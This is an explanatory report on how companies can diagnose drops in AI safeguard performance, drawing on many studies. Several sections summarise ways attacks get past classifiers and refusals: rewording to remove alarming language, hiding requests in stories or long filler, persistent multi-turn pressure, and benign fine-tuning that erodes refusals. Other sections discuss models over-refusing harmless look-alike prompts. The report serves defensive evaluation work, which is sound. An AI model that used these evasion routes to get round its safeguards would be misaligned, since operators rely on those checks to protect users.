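A company that buys its classifier can't retrain it without one of its training data sources, but it can test the classifier on matched pairs. The company changes one property of an input while keeping the intent the same, then compares the classifier's outputs for the two versions.

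Suppose most of January's attacks came from a public collection with a standard layout, while June's testers wrote free text. The company rewrites all 500 of January's attacks as free text, keeping each request and attack method. The input classifier flagged 300 of the originals and flags 255 of the rewrites. It catches 60 attacks only in the standard layout and 15 only as free text. Detection falls by 9 ± 3.3 points, calculated with the formula for paired results used in the crossed test. Changing the layout alone therefore reproduces most of the ten-point difference between January's and June's attacks.

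The company then writes each of 1,000 harmless prompts in both layouts. If the classifier flags 10 of the free-text versions and 180 of the versions in the public collection's layout, it is treating the layout as a sign of harm.

The same method works for other properties:

- **Language:** translate the input, and have a fluent reader confirm that the intent survived.
- **Length:** add harmless, irrelevant text around the request.
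- **Topic:** vary the subject of harmless inputs, because changing the subject of a harmful request usually changes how harmful it is.

Any rewording will flip some verdicts, so the company also needs control pairs that change the wording but not the property under test. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested six guard models, which are language models trained as safety classifiers, on texts reworded to keep the same meaning. The label changed for fewer than 1% of the texts a model had confidently rated safe, but for 36% to 75% of those it had confidently rated unsafe. A team that ignored this background rate could easily mistake flips that any rewording might cause for an effect of layout or language.

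*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested five guardrails and found that adding even one harmless, irrelevant document to the context could change their judgements, although the intent of the exchange stayed the same.

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the method to test whether a model's refusals depend on where a question appears in the prompt. They put two harmless exam questions in each prompt. Llama-3 refused 0.5% of the first questions and 4% of the second. After training with StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, it refused 6% of the first and 90% of the second. Attacks in such training data tend to come late in the prompt, and they conclude that the model learned to treat whatever comes late as suspect.

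### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Most red-team suites contain only attacks, so a classifier can improve its score by flagging anything that resembles one. Testing the classifier on harmless prompts that resemble attacks exposes this weakness. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words that are common in prompt injections, such as "ignore".

Li and colleagues ran five commercial and open guard models on harmless prompts containing trigger words, then removed the words and ran the prompts again. ProtectAIv2 flagged 53.9% of the prompts with the trigger words and 23.8% without them, so the words account for over half of its false alarms. A model from the company Deepset flagged 87.6% with the words and 86.7% without them. It flags too many harmless prompts in general, including 65.9% of ordinary ones. An evaluator therefore has to remove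 the trigger words and measure the change to establish that a model relies on them, because a high false-positive rate on these prompts can have other causes.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tried the reverse on probes that were at least 98% accurate on data like their training data. They replaced the dangerous part of harmful requests with something innocent, while keeping the grammar and length. For example, a request for bomb-making instructions became one about baking. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When the researchers reworded the harmless versions to remove the typical phrasing of the attack datasets, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless.

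That is good evidence that phrasing raised the scores, but weaker evidence that the probes ignored meaning altogether, because the rewording test used only harmless text. A probe that fails to flag anything in an unfamiliar style would have produced the same result. A full test needs harmful and harmless requests, each in both styles.

Wang and colleagues also ran a simpler check that any developer could copy. They trained a classifier that only counts words and short phrases. On the datasets where the probes looked strong, its accuracy was between 84% and 100%, and mostly above 95%. If counting words is enough to get a nearly perfect score on a test, a high score on that test is weak evidence that a classifier can recognise harmful intent.

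Newer guard models handle trigger words better. Granite, the worst of the models compared in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), flagged 1.8% of NotInject prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Several others flagged almost none. A classifier that never flags anything would also pass this test, so look-alikes are informative only alongside real attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) sensibly uses one test set that mixes unfamiliar injections with look-alikes and a separate one with no deliberate look-alikes.

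A shortcut can also depend on a combination of features. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested SecAlign, another defence against prompt injection, on harmless text containing words such as "override" and "bypass". SecAlign refused 3.3% to 6.7% of the general examples, but 45% to 65% of those that also used security terms. Testing the words only in everyday sentences would have hidden most of the problem. The test used only 61 harmless samples in total, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference is too large to be explained by chance.

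### Inputs longer than those in training

Input length deserves its own test because developers often train on short inputs to save money. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes that detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models, for help with cyberattacks. Their short harmful prompts had fewer than 10,000 tokens. They made long ones by placing harmful requests before, after or among large amounts of ordinary code. Their long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

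The simplest probe scores each token and averages the scores, so a short harmful passage barely changes the result in a long prompt. Suppose 200 harmful tokens score 4 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above 0. A 400-token prompt containing the passage averages 1.5 and is flagged. A 900,000-token prompt containing it averages about −0.999, compared with −1 for a harmless prompt of the same length. Moving the threshold would not help, because ordinary variation between harmless prompts would be much larger than this difference of 0.001.

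The researchers' results fit this account:

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighted average ("attention"), short training inputs | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| The same design, with long training inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest weighted average in any ten-token window, short training inputs | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
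| Highest-scoring individual tokens (one version), short training inputs | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

The long attacks came from a different set of requests, so these are not strict matched pairs. But both attention probes were tested on the same long attacks, and the one trained on long inputs missed 1.3% of them, compared with 87.9% for the other. The requests were therefore detectable, and the misses were an artefact of how the other probe was built. Training on long inputs worked but cost 22 times as much. Using the highest-scoring window instead of an average gave a similar result without any long training data. Detection alone is not enough to judge a repair, since the probe in the last row of the table caught every long attack but also flagged most of the harmless prompts.

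Fixing the length problem left other weaknesses. When the researchers had a language model hide each short attack inside a story, the window probe missed 42.5% of the attacks, compared with 8.6% of the original requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 20.7%, up from 8.6%. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

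### Leaving out a whole kind of attack

Even a well-built classifier will do worse on an attack unlike anything in its training data. The company can estimate how much worse by removing every example of one known attack family from the training data, retraining the classifier, and testing it on that family.

Fomin did this for broad categories. The probe's accuracy on direct harmful requests was 44.6% when its training data left out both datasets of them, compared with 71.1% when it left out one at a time. For jailbreaks, accuracy was 69.8% when the whole category was left out and 70.8% when a single dataset was. For injections hidden in outside material, the difference was 0.7 points. So training on one jailbreak dataset had barely helped the probe with the other. Either the probe learned details specific to each dataset, or "jailbreak" covers attacks that have little in common.

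*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) held out narrower categories of jailbreak from training and kept the ratio of jailbreaks to harmless prompts constant. Detection fell most for appeals to ethics, the category whose meaning differed most from the rest. Some of the variation between categories came from differences in how much training data was left, a risk in this test whenever one category is much larger than the others.

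The company can compare how its classifier does on new attacks with these results. Suppose it leaves each known attack family out of the training data in turn, and the retrained classifiers miss between 45% and 65% of the omitted family. If the current classifier misses 60% of a new family, that is about what novelty alone would cause, but if it misses 95%, the company should look for a specific flaw.

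A classifier's poor score on new prompts can be hard to interpret. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Qwen3Guard-8B was 91.0% accurate on public benchmark prompts but only 33.8% accurate on 145 prompts written for the study. The paper suggests that the model overfit to the public benchmarks. But the intent of the new prompts was hidden in context, while the public ones were openly harmful, so the new prompts may have been harder to classify. Testing the model on public prompts rewritten in the new style would help separate the two explanations.

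### Choosing the remedy

| Pattern of results | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks get through after a change of layout, language or source, and harmless text in the old style sets off alarms | A shortcut | Add attacks in the new style and harmless text in the old style to the training data |
| Known attacks get through when surrounded by a lot of harmless text | The classifier's design, or a lack of long training inputs | Change how the classifier combines scores, or train it on long inputs |
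| Known attacks are caught in every style, but a new method gets through in every style | A new attack | Collect varied examples of the method and retrain |

In the running example, the input classifier fits the first row. Adding June's attacks to the training data would probably raise its score, but if all the free text in that data were harmful, the classifier could learn to treat free text as a sign of harm instead. So the training data also needs harmless examples in both layouts. Li and colleagues suggest training on harmless look-alikes for the same reason, but they did not test this and say its effect on attack detection is unclear.

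As with patched attacks, the company should test the repair on examples not used in training, preferably pairs with different authors and trigger words.

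## Finding out why a model refuses less

In the running example, the main model's refusals did not cause the drop, because the model answered half of the attacks that reached it in each of the four crossed runs. But suppose that in July the company fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on records of customer-service conversations. With both classifiers switched off, the old version refused 350 of January's 500 attacks (70%), and the new version refuses 275 (55%).

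A refusal is harder to investigate than a classifier's verdict because it has no separate score to inspect. It can also change with the randomness in how the model picks words, the system prompt, how the operator compresses the model, and the conversation's length. The company has to find the cause by changing one thing at a time and counting refusals.

### Asking more than once

The first test is to give both versions the same prompts several times. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature sets how random the word choice is). A language-model judge labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests.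 At temperature zero it changed for 5% to 12%, and at the highest temperature for 13% to 24%.

Some of this was judge error. At zero temperature, Qwen 2.5 gave the same answer all five times to 154 of the requests, yet for nine of those requests the judge did not give the identical answers the same label.

On Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority of 20 answers to the same request for 92.5% of requests. Mismatches in opposite directions cancel out in an overall refusal rate, but they make any list of "requests the new version no longer refuses" unreliable. Overall rates can also hide many changes in individual answers. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites work in which compressing models flipped 5% to 13.6% of their answers between right and wrong, while accuracy fell by less than 2%.

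The company should therefore begin with a null test, which means running the old version twice on the same 500 attacks. Suppose the two runs disagree on 50 attacks, 25 in each direction. When the company then compares the old version with the new one, 110 attacks go from refused to answered and 35 go from answered to refused. By the formula for paired results, the refusal rate fell by 15 ± 4.5 percentage points, so the new version really does refuse less.

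### Refusing less of everything

A model that refuses fewer harmful requests may have become worse at recognising them or more willing to answer anything. To find out which, the company needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Suppose it has 500 of these and the old version refused 50.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Separation |
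|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 70% | 10% | 1.81 |
| New version, if it refuses less of everything | 55% | 5% | 1.77 |
| New version, if it discriminates less well | 55% | 18% | 1.04 |

The last column treats the model as if it had a hidden score and a threshold, with normally distributed scores of equal spread for the two groups. The distance between the group averages, in standard deviations, is then

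*d*′ = *z*(share of harmful refused) − *z*(share of harmless refused),

where *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share *p* of the curve below it. A model has no such score that anyone can read, so *d*′ is only a convenient summary.

In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), researchers removed layers from small language models to reduce the computation they needed, then retrained them to repair the damage. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of harmless ones. After pruning and a repair method that used no safety data, it refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. By the formula, separation fell from 1.86 to 1.55. If separation had stayed at 1.86, a model refusing 6% of harmless prompts would have refused about 62% of unsafe ones. By this estimate, about 35 of the 47 percentage points lost came from a general reluctance to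 refuse, and the other 12 came from a poorer ability to tell unsafe prompts from harmless ones. A repair method that included safety data restored the original behaviour, including the excessive refusals.

Harmless questions also change how to interpret a well-known early study. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. They wrote 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly, and labelled the responses by hand. GPT-4 answered 21% of the questions in March and 5% in June. When they added a popular jailbreak, it answered 78% in March and 31% in June.

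GPT-4 refused more of the sensitive questions, but that alone doesn't show it had become better at recognising harm, because it also stopped answering most of 1,506 questions from public opinion polls. Its response rate on those fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. Chen and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer, but outsiders couldn't confirm this.

GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction, from answering 2% of sensitive questions to answering 8%. With only 100 questions, this is weak evidence. If eight questions changed in one direction and two in the other, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT more closely, with fixed questions every month and every day, but set aside the question of why the answers changed.

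### Side effects of harmless training

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. Qi and colleagues showed this for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, using ordinary instructions and answers, and later researchers found it in many other models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on school mathematics problems weakened refusals substantially, though less than training on harmful examples did. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the finding to models that take speech and other sound as input.

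Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured how little training it takes. They fine-tuned two open models on examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, either by adjusting all the weights or by using LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added weights. They then recorded the attack success rate on a benchmark of harmful requests:

| Model and method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
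|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

The Llama result partly reflects general damage to the model. A hundred examples also cut Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 69% to 55%. But Qwen's refusals collapsed too, and its MMLU score fell by only about five points.

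The models seem to have kept their ability to recognise harmful requests. In models trained on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to cut the attack success rate to zero. Without any retraining, making every answer begin with a refusal phrase cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in a Llama model that had received extra safety training on about 10,000 examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in one that had received 256. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly breaks the link between recognising harm and refusing.

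They support this by copying activations from the safe model into the damaged one. Copying the final layer's activations restored 97% of the preference for refusing. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because those activations almost completely determine the next word anyway, so the quick recovery is better evidence.

Before blaming the training data, the company should check how much the result varies by chance between training runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes 150 checkpoints that were fine-tuned from two small open models and then tested on 440 unsafe instructions. In the most extreme case, two training runs that differed only in their random seed produced models that carried out 73% and 82% of the instructions. A team that trained only one model with each of two methods could easily mistake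 a gap like that for a difference between the methods.

Fraser and colleagues also ran a control that the company could copy. They kept the questions in the training data but replaced the human-written answers with the model's own. Fine-tuning on this version did much less damage, which suggests that the damage came mainly from the content or style of the human-written answers rather than from the fine-tuning process itself.

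Suppose the company repeats its July fine-tuning with five seeds, and the resulting models refuse between 52% and 58% of the attacks. A model trained on the same customer questions, but with the old model's answers, refuses 68%. The staff-written answers are then the likely cause of the drop. Adding some safety examples to the training data is an easy first repair, but the company should then re-run the harmless look-alikes to check that the repaired model doesn't refuse them needlessly. Guo and colleagues checked their repaired models on general tests of knowledge and reading, which would reveal little about such refusals.

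### Changed settings

The model may be the same even though something around it has changed. In 2025, for example, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT would route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. An evaluator who sent the same sensitive prompts to ChatGPT before and after such a change would be testing two different models.

Settings that save money can also weaken refusals. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) tested methods that shorten a long input into a compact internal form before the model reads it. Llama 2's refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 99% to 77%.

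The effect of quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, is harder to predict. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that it can weaken or strengthen the tendency to refuse, and *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) points out that earlier audits disagree about which way refusals change. The second paper also identifies a control that those audits lacked, which is to add an error of the same size to the weights without quantizing them. If refusals fall just as much, quantization affects safety no more than any other error of that size would.

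The effect of temperature is no more predictable. Fraser and colleagues found that a higher temperature made their Llama models carry out more unsafe instructions but had no clear effect on their Mistral models. Larsen found that full compliance was least common at the highest temperature, possibly because the answers were less coherent.

To find the setting responsible, the company can start from the new configuration and restore one old setting at a time. Suppose July's release had also shortened the standing instructions and quantized the weights, and the new configuration refuses 55% of the attacks. Restoring the old instructions raises this to 68%, while restoring the full-precision weights gives 56% and restoring the old model gives 57%. The shorter instructions then account for most of the fall, and the company can reverse that part without any training.

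Evaluators should count incoherent answers separately. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sorts answers into coherent refusals, coherent harmful answers and incoherent text. A model that produces gibberish refuses less often but gives attackers nothing useful, and more safety training is the wrong way to fix it.

### A deliberate change of policy

Sometimes a model refuses less because its developer wanted it to. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes safe completions, a method introduced with GPT-5 that trains the model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits. The model may give a partial or general answer where more detail would be unsafe. A test that counts refusals would show a drop in refusals even if the model gave no dangerous details.

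The company can check by labelling both versions' answers under both policies. Suppose the new policy allows general explanations of dangerous subjects, and the labellers find these numbers of violations among 500 answers:

| | Violations under the old policy | Violations under the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 150 | 95 |
| New version | 225 | 100 |

Violations rise by 75 under the old policy but by only 5 under the new one, so the model is mostly doing what its developers now want. If the last figure were 170 instead of 100, the new version would be giving many more answers that even the new policy prohibits. Labelling can't show whether the new policy is wise. Attackers can also get the answers it newly permits, so the company should have experts judge how useful those answers would be to them.

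Scoring both versions of a model against only the new policy can make an update look better than it was. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) compared two versions of GPT-5 using its new guides to desirable behaviour. Compliance rose from 27% to 92% in difficult conversations about mental health, from 50% to 97% in those about emotional reliance on AI, and from 77% to 91% in those about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI had long included self-harm in its standard safety tests and was only then adding the other two subjects. The pattern fits the idea that the older version scored badly partly because nobody had trained it to the new definitions, although it may just have had more room to improve on the added subjects. OpenAI warns that later measurements may not be directly comparable, because its definitions and methods keep changing.

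### Reliance on alarming words

Trained refusals can also depend on a shortcut, such as whether a request sounds criminal. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, rewrote requests from public safety benchmarks to remove openly alarming language while keeping the intent. Across ten models, the average attack success rate rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench and from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench. They conclude that the alarming language caused most of the refusals and that such benchmarks overstate safety.

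The increase is large enough that some of it is surely real, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wording. The rewriting also changed the setting of the requests, which may have made the harm harder for both people and models to see. GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the answers, and its instructions for judging differed between the original and rewritten versions. Golchin and Wetter work for Labelbox, which sells data for training and testing AI, so they have a commercial interest in finding the public datasets inadequate.

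A cleaner test would use pairs of requests that differ only in vocabulary and make the intent equally clear. Suppose the company hasn't changed its model, but it replaces its test set with requests in everyday language and refusals fall from 70% to 55%. Writers then reword the 500 old requests in everyday language, and the model refuses 57% of them. Rewording alone therefore reproduces 13 points of the 15-point drop. In the reverse check, if the model refuses 24% of harmless requests that contain alarming words and 3% of the same requests without them, it is reacting to the words.

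Evaluators should run this test on both versions of a model, because an update can make the dependence worse without affecting the usual score. Suppose the old version refuses 70% of blunt requests and 64% of plain ones, and the new version refuses 69% and 45%. A suite of blunt requests would show almost no change.

### Different subjects and longer conversations

A model may also refuse less because the requests are of a different kind. In Larsen's data, the label was unstable (fewer than 16 of the 20 answers agreed) for 89% of requests about copyrighted material and for none of the requests about self-harm, though there were only 15 self-harm requests. Larsen suggests that models answer inconsistently when the line between harmful and harmless is unclear.

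As with attack families, a change in the mix of subjects can change the overall refusal rate even if the model behaves the same way. If a model refuses 95% of self-harm requests and 45% of copyright requests, its overall refusal rate is 70% when the two are equally common, but 55% when there are four copyright requests for every self-harm request. Comparing refusal rates separately for each subject reveals this.

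Conversation length is a less obvious difference. In August 2025, after cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long interactions, as parts of the model's safety training degrade. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards were meant to prevent. OpenAI gave no failure rates at the time. In October, it estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen for being likely to cause failures. OpenAI ran this test itself, but the choice of hard cases makes the figure more informative than an average over ordinary chats.

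*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that, as a simulated user persisted, every model tested became much more likely to comply with harmful requests it had at first refused. A classifier rated more of the user's messages as safe later in the conversations, yet the models' answers kept getting worse. This suggests that the earlier messages affected the answers, but a later message can look innocent and still pursue the original goal, so the experiment doesn't establish that the history alone was responsible.

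*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of length alone by adding random filler text to harmful tasks for AI agents. With 200,000 tokens of filler, GPT-4.1-nano refused about 40% of the tasks, up from about 5%. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%, to about 10% according to the paper's abstract but to half the original rate according to its main text. At that length, Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even the harmless tasks, so refusing less didn't lead it to complete harmful ones. Ranking the three models' risks by refusal rate alone would therefore have been misleading.

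The company can separate the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of persuasion by placing the same requests at different points in a conversation. Suppose the model refuses 90% of the requests when they come first, 88% when they follow 40 messages of unrelated small talk, and 60% when they follow 40 messages that lead up to the subject. Length then accounts for 2 points of the drop, and the content of the earlier messages accounts for the other 28. If the small talk alone had reduced refusals to 60%, the company would look for a fault in how the model handles long inputs, such as a limit that cuts off its standing instructions.

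When the content causes the failure, the model needs to take account of how the conversation has developed. OpenAI later tried giving its models short summaries of safety-relevant context. It reported that GPT-5.5 Instant's safe-response performance improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm, with no meaningful difference in users' preferences in everyday chats.

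## Establishing that the attacks or inputs have changed

January's safeguard stopped 96% of January's attacks and 88% of June's. The crossed test held everything else fixed, so June's attacks must have been harder for that safeguard to stop, but the test doesn't show how they differed. The company needs evidence about the attacks themselves before it concludes that the threat changed. Failing to find a fault in the safeguard isn't enough, because a fault it overlooked would produce the same scores.

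### Dating and grouping the attacks

The company can gather that evidence in six steps:

1. Record when each attack first appeared, as well as when the testers added it.
2. Group the attacks into families by the method they use.
3. Compare each family's share of the attacks in the two periods.
4. Run one fixed version of the safeguard on both sets and measure its miss rate within each family.
5. List the families that were absent from the safeguard's training data.
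6. Compare the harmless traffic of the two periods in the same way.

The data has to include dates. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that a single snapshot can't show change over time, however the evaluator splits it. The date of collection isn't enough. If testers find an attack in April that had been circulating since December, the collection date makes an old attack look new.

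Attacks are hard to group reliably. Malware researchers have sorted harmful software into families for decades, yet *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) reports that antivirus products often disagree about which family a program belongs to. Careful labelling takes days to weeks of manual analysis, and malware authors copy one another's code, which makes families harder to tell apart. Jailbreak authors also borrow from each other. The same people should therefore label the attacks from both periods, using one written definition and without knowing which period each attack comes from. Otherwise, a change in labelling habits could look like a change in the attacks.

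Re-running old attacks can also introduce an unintended difference. Operators often put the current date in the model's system prompt, so attacks first run in January would have a different date when re-run in June. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) found that no plausible date significantly changed how often models refused safe prompts, but some implausible ones raised Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate from 6% to between 18% and 22%. Probes that flagged 1% of harmless prompts at their original date flagged 10% to 12% when the date was 1963. A five-month gap probably matters much less, but keeping the date the same is easy.

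### A lower score with the same miss rates

Suppose the company sorts its attacks into two families. January's safeguard, taken as a whole, misses 2% of family A and 22% of family B. Family B made up 10% of January's attacks and 50% of June's, so the overall miss rates are

January: 0.90 × 2% + 0.10 × 22% = 4%

June: 0.50 × 2% + 0.50 × 22% = 12%

Measured protection falls from 96% to 88% with no change in either family's miss rate.

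Other changes could have produced the same 12%:

| | Family A | Family B | Family C | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 90% of attacks, 2% missed | 10% of attacks, 22% missed | None | 4% |
| June, if only the proportions changed | 50% of attacks, 2% missed | 50% of attacks, 22% missed | None | 12% |
| June, if the known families changed | 90% of attacks, 10% missed | 10% of attacks, 30% missed | None | 12% |
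| June, if a new family appeared | 72% of attacks, 2% missed | 8% of attacks, 22% missed | 20% of attacks, 44% missed | 12% |

The company's data match the second row, but January's data include only 50 family B attacks. Of these, 11 succeeded, which gives a 95% interval for the miss rate of about 13% to 35%. The measured change in family B's miss rate is zero, with a margin of about 13 points either way, so the rate could still have risen. The growth in family B's share of attacks is more certain. Variants of a template all belong to the same family, so if each suite has 50 templates, the sample size for comparing shares is 50 rather than 500. Even with this smaller sample size, the increase is 40 ± 16 points.

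The fall to 88% is a threat shift, because the score would have held if family B had stayed at a tenth of the attacks. It is also an exposed latent weakness if the company can name the design choice behind the 22%. For example, family B might use disguised answers like those that got past Anthropic's earlier output classifier, and the company's January classifier, like Anthropic's, might be unable to see the prompt. The classifier would have had that flaw in January too, but family B was then too small to pull the overall score below 96%. The input classifier's reliance on layout may also contribute if family B's attacks more often come as free text. If the company had broken down January's results by family, it would have seen the problem five months earlier.

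### New families and altered old ones

Malware researchers also distinguish new families from changes within known ones. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) cites work that calls the first a semantic shift and the second a covariate shift. A new family may require a new category and new training examples, while a changed family may require only fresh examples or a classifier that relies less on the details that changed.

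An evaluator can isolate changes within known families by keeping the list of families fixed. *AndroTruth* (2025), a dataset of Android malware, includes such a test. The researchers trained two classifiers on samples from before a cutoff year and tested them on later samples from the same families. Both did much worse than when the researchers shuffled the dates. New families can't explain the drop, though a shortage of early training data may explain part of it.

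Malware families change at different speeds. *FARM* (2026), a system for classifying malware, includes a check for samples that have drifted from what it learned. In one family, the check treated 333 of 500 evolved samples as familiar, and the system classified all of them correctly. In two others, it flagged more drift and made more mistakes. An average over all the families would not show where retraining is most urgent.

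### Checking harmless traffic

A change in inputs can make a safeguard miss more attacks or block more harmless requests. F1, a common summary score, combines precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) with recall (the true-positive rate), so it can fall for either reason. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found both failures among prompt injection detectors. When the subject changed to computer code, one detector missed far more attacks but still raised few false alarms. Another still caught attacks in code but blocked many more harmless requests when the subject was law.

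Harmless requests can also change in form alone. When the researchers gave harmless inputs an opening that resembled an authoritative instruction, one detector flagged about 92% of them. An operator whose customers started using such a format would see many false alarms even with no new attacks. Raising the threshold to stop them could then let more attacks through, so a change in harmless traffic can eventually lower measured protection.

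### Testing in order of time

Malware research has a well-developed method for testing classifiers on changing inputs. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, examined why Android malware detectors with near-perfect published scores might do much worse in use. They collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, and tested two well-known detectors under different arrangements of the dates:

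| Arrangement of the data | F1, DREBIN | F1, MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| All dates shuffled together | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Harmful and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Shuffling inflates the score because the training data then contain relatives of nearly every malware family in the test. In real use, some families don't exist yet when the developer trains the detector.

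Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules. Every training item must be older than every test item. Within each test period, the harmful and harmless items must date from the same time. The share of harmful items in the test must be realistic. The second rule matters because if all the malware is older than the harmless apps, a detector can separate them just by checking for features of the Android system that only newer apps use. A company that tests June's attacks alongside harmless prompts from the previous year runs the same risk.

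They also propose a single score for a classifier's performance over time, called Area Under Time. If *f*(*k*) is the F1 score (or another measure) in month *k*, then over *N* months

AUT = [1/(*N* − 1)] × Σ [*f*(*k*) + *f*(*k* + 1)]/2,

with the sum running from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1. Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give 0.7, and so would a steady 0.7, so the monthly figures are still needed to see a decline. Over 24 months, a deep-learning detector scored 0.64 and DREBIN 0.58, although DREBIN was better for the first few months.

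A time-ordered test also needs a baseline from the training period. *Drift Happens* (2026) sets aside 30% of the data from each period for testing, so later decline can be measured against a model's score on held-out data from its own training period. A low score in both periods would mean that the model was never good, rather than that it got worse.

Even a clear decline is only indirect evidence that the inputs changed, because it also depends on the classifier. In *SEROA* (2026), a study of encrypted network traffic, three existing classifiers had F1 scores, averaged over the types of traffic, above 90% with shuffled data and about 75% with data in time order. The study then compared the inputs directly by measuring how much each feature's distribution differed between the training and test data, once with the data split by date and once with it split at random. The random split shows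 how much difference chance alone produces, and any difference beyond that is evidence of change over time. The company could do the same with the length, language and layout of its prompts, without knowing which prompts are harmful.

### Ten months of dated jailbreaks

JailbreaksOverTime applies time-ordered testing to AI safeguards. Piet and colleagues built the dataset from three sources, with about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks coming from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The researchers recovered the votes from 188 archived copies of the site, dated from February to December 2023. For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks at random from those on the site. Half the time, on average, they imitated a novice, who picks a jailbreak in proportion to its total votes. Otherwise they imitated an experienced user, who picks in proportion to how fast its votes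 are rising.

About 900 more come from JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts from places such as Reddit and Discord. The researchers relabelled it by hand, because many of its supposed jailbreaks were role-play stories or lacked a harmful request. Most of the remaining jailbreaks in both collections were reusable templates, so the researchers attached a different harmful request to each copy. The 19,650 harmless prompts come from WildChat, a record of real conversations with chatbots over the same months.

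The detector is a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, that the researchers fine-tuned on the first month of data. They compared this fixed detector with one they retrained every week on its own labels. Each week, the current detector labeled that week's prompts as jailbreaks or harmless, the researchers added the labeled prompts to the training data, and the retrained detector handled the next week's prompts. People labeled only the first month of data.

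The results depend on the false-positive rate at which the researchers set the threshold:

| Jailbreaks missed | At 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained, whole test period | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Never retrained, last month | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels, whole test period | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels, last month | 0.3% | 0.3% |

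The rise from 0.2% to 5.5% applies to the stricter setting. If the operator had accepted ten times as many false alarms, the detector would have missed only 2.5% in the last month. The whole-period averages come from ten training runs, with a margin of about 2 points for the fixed detector, but the last-month figures come from a single run.

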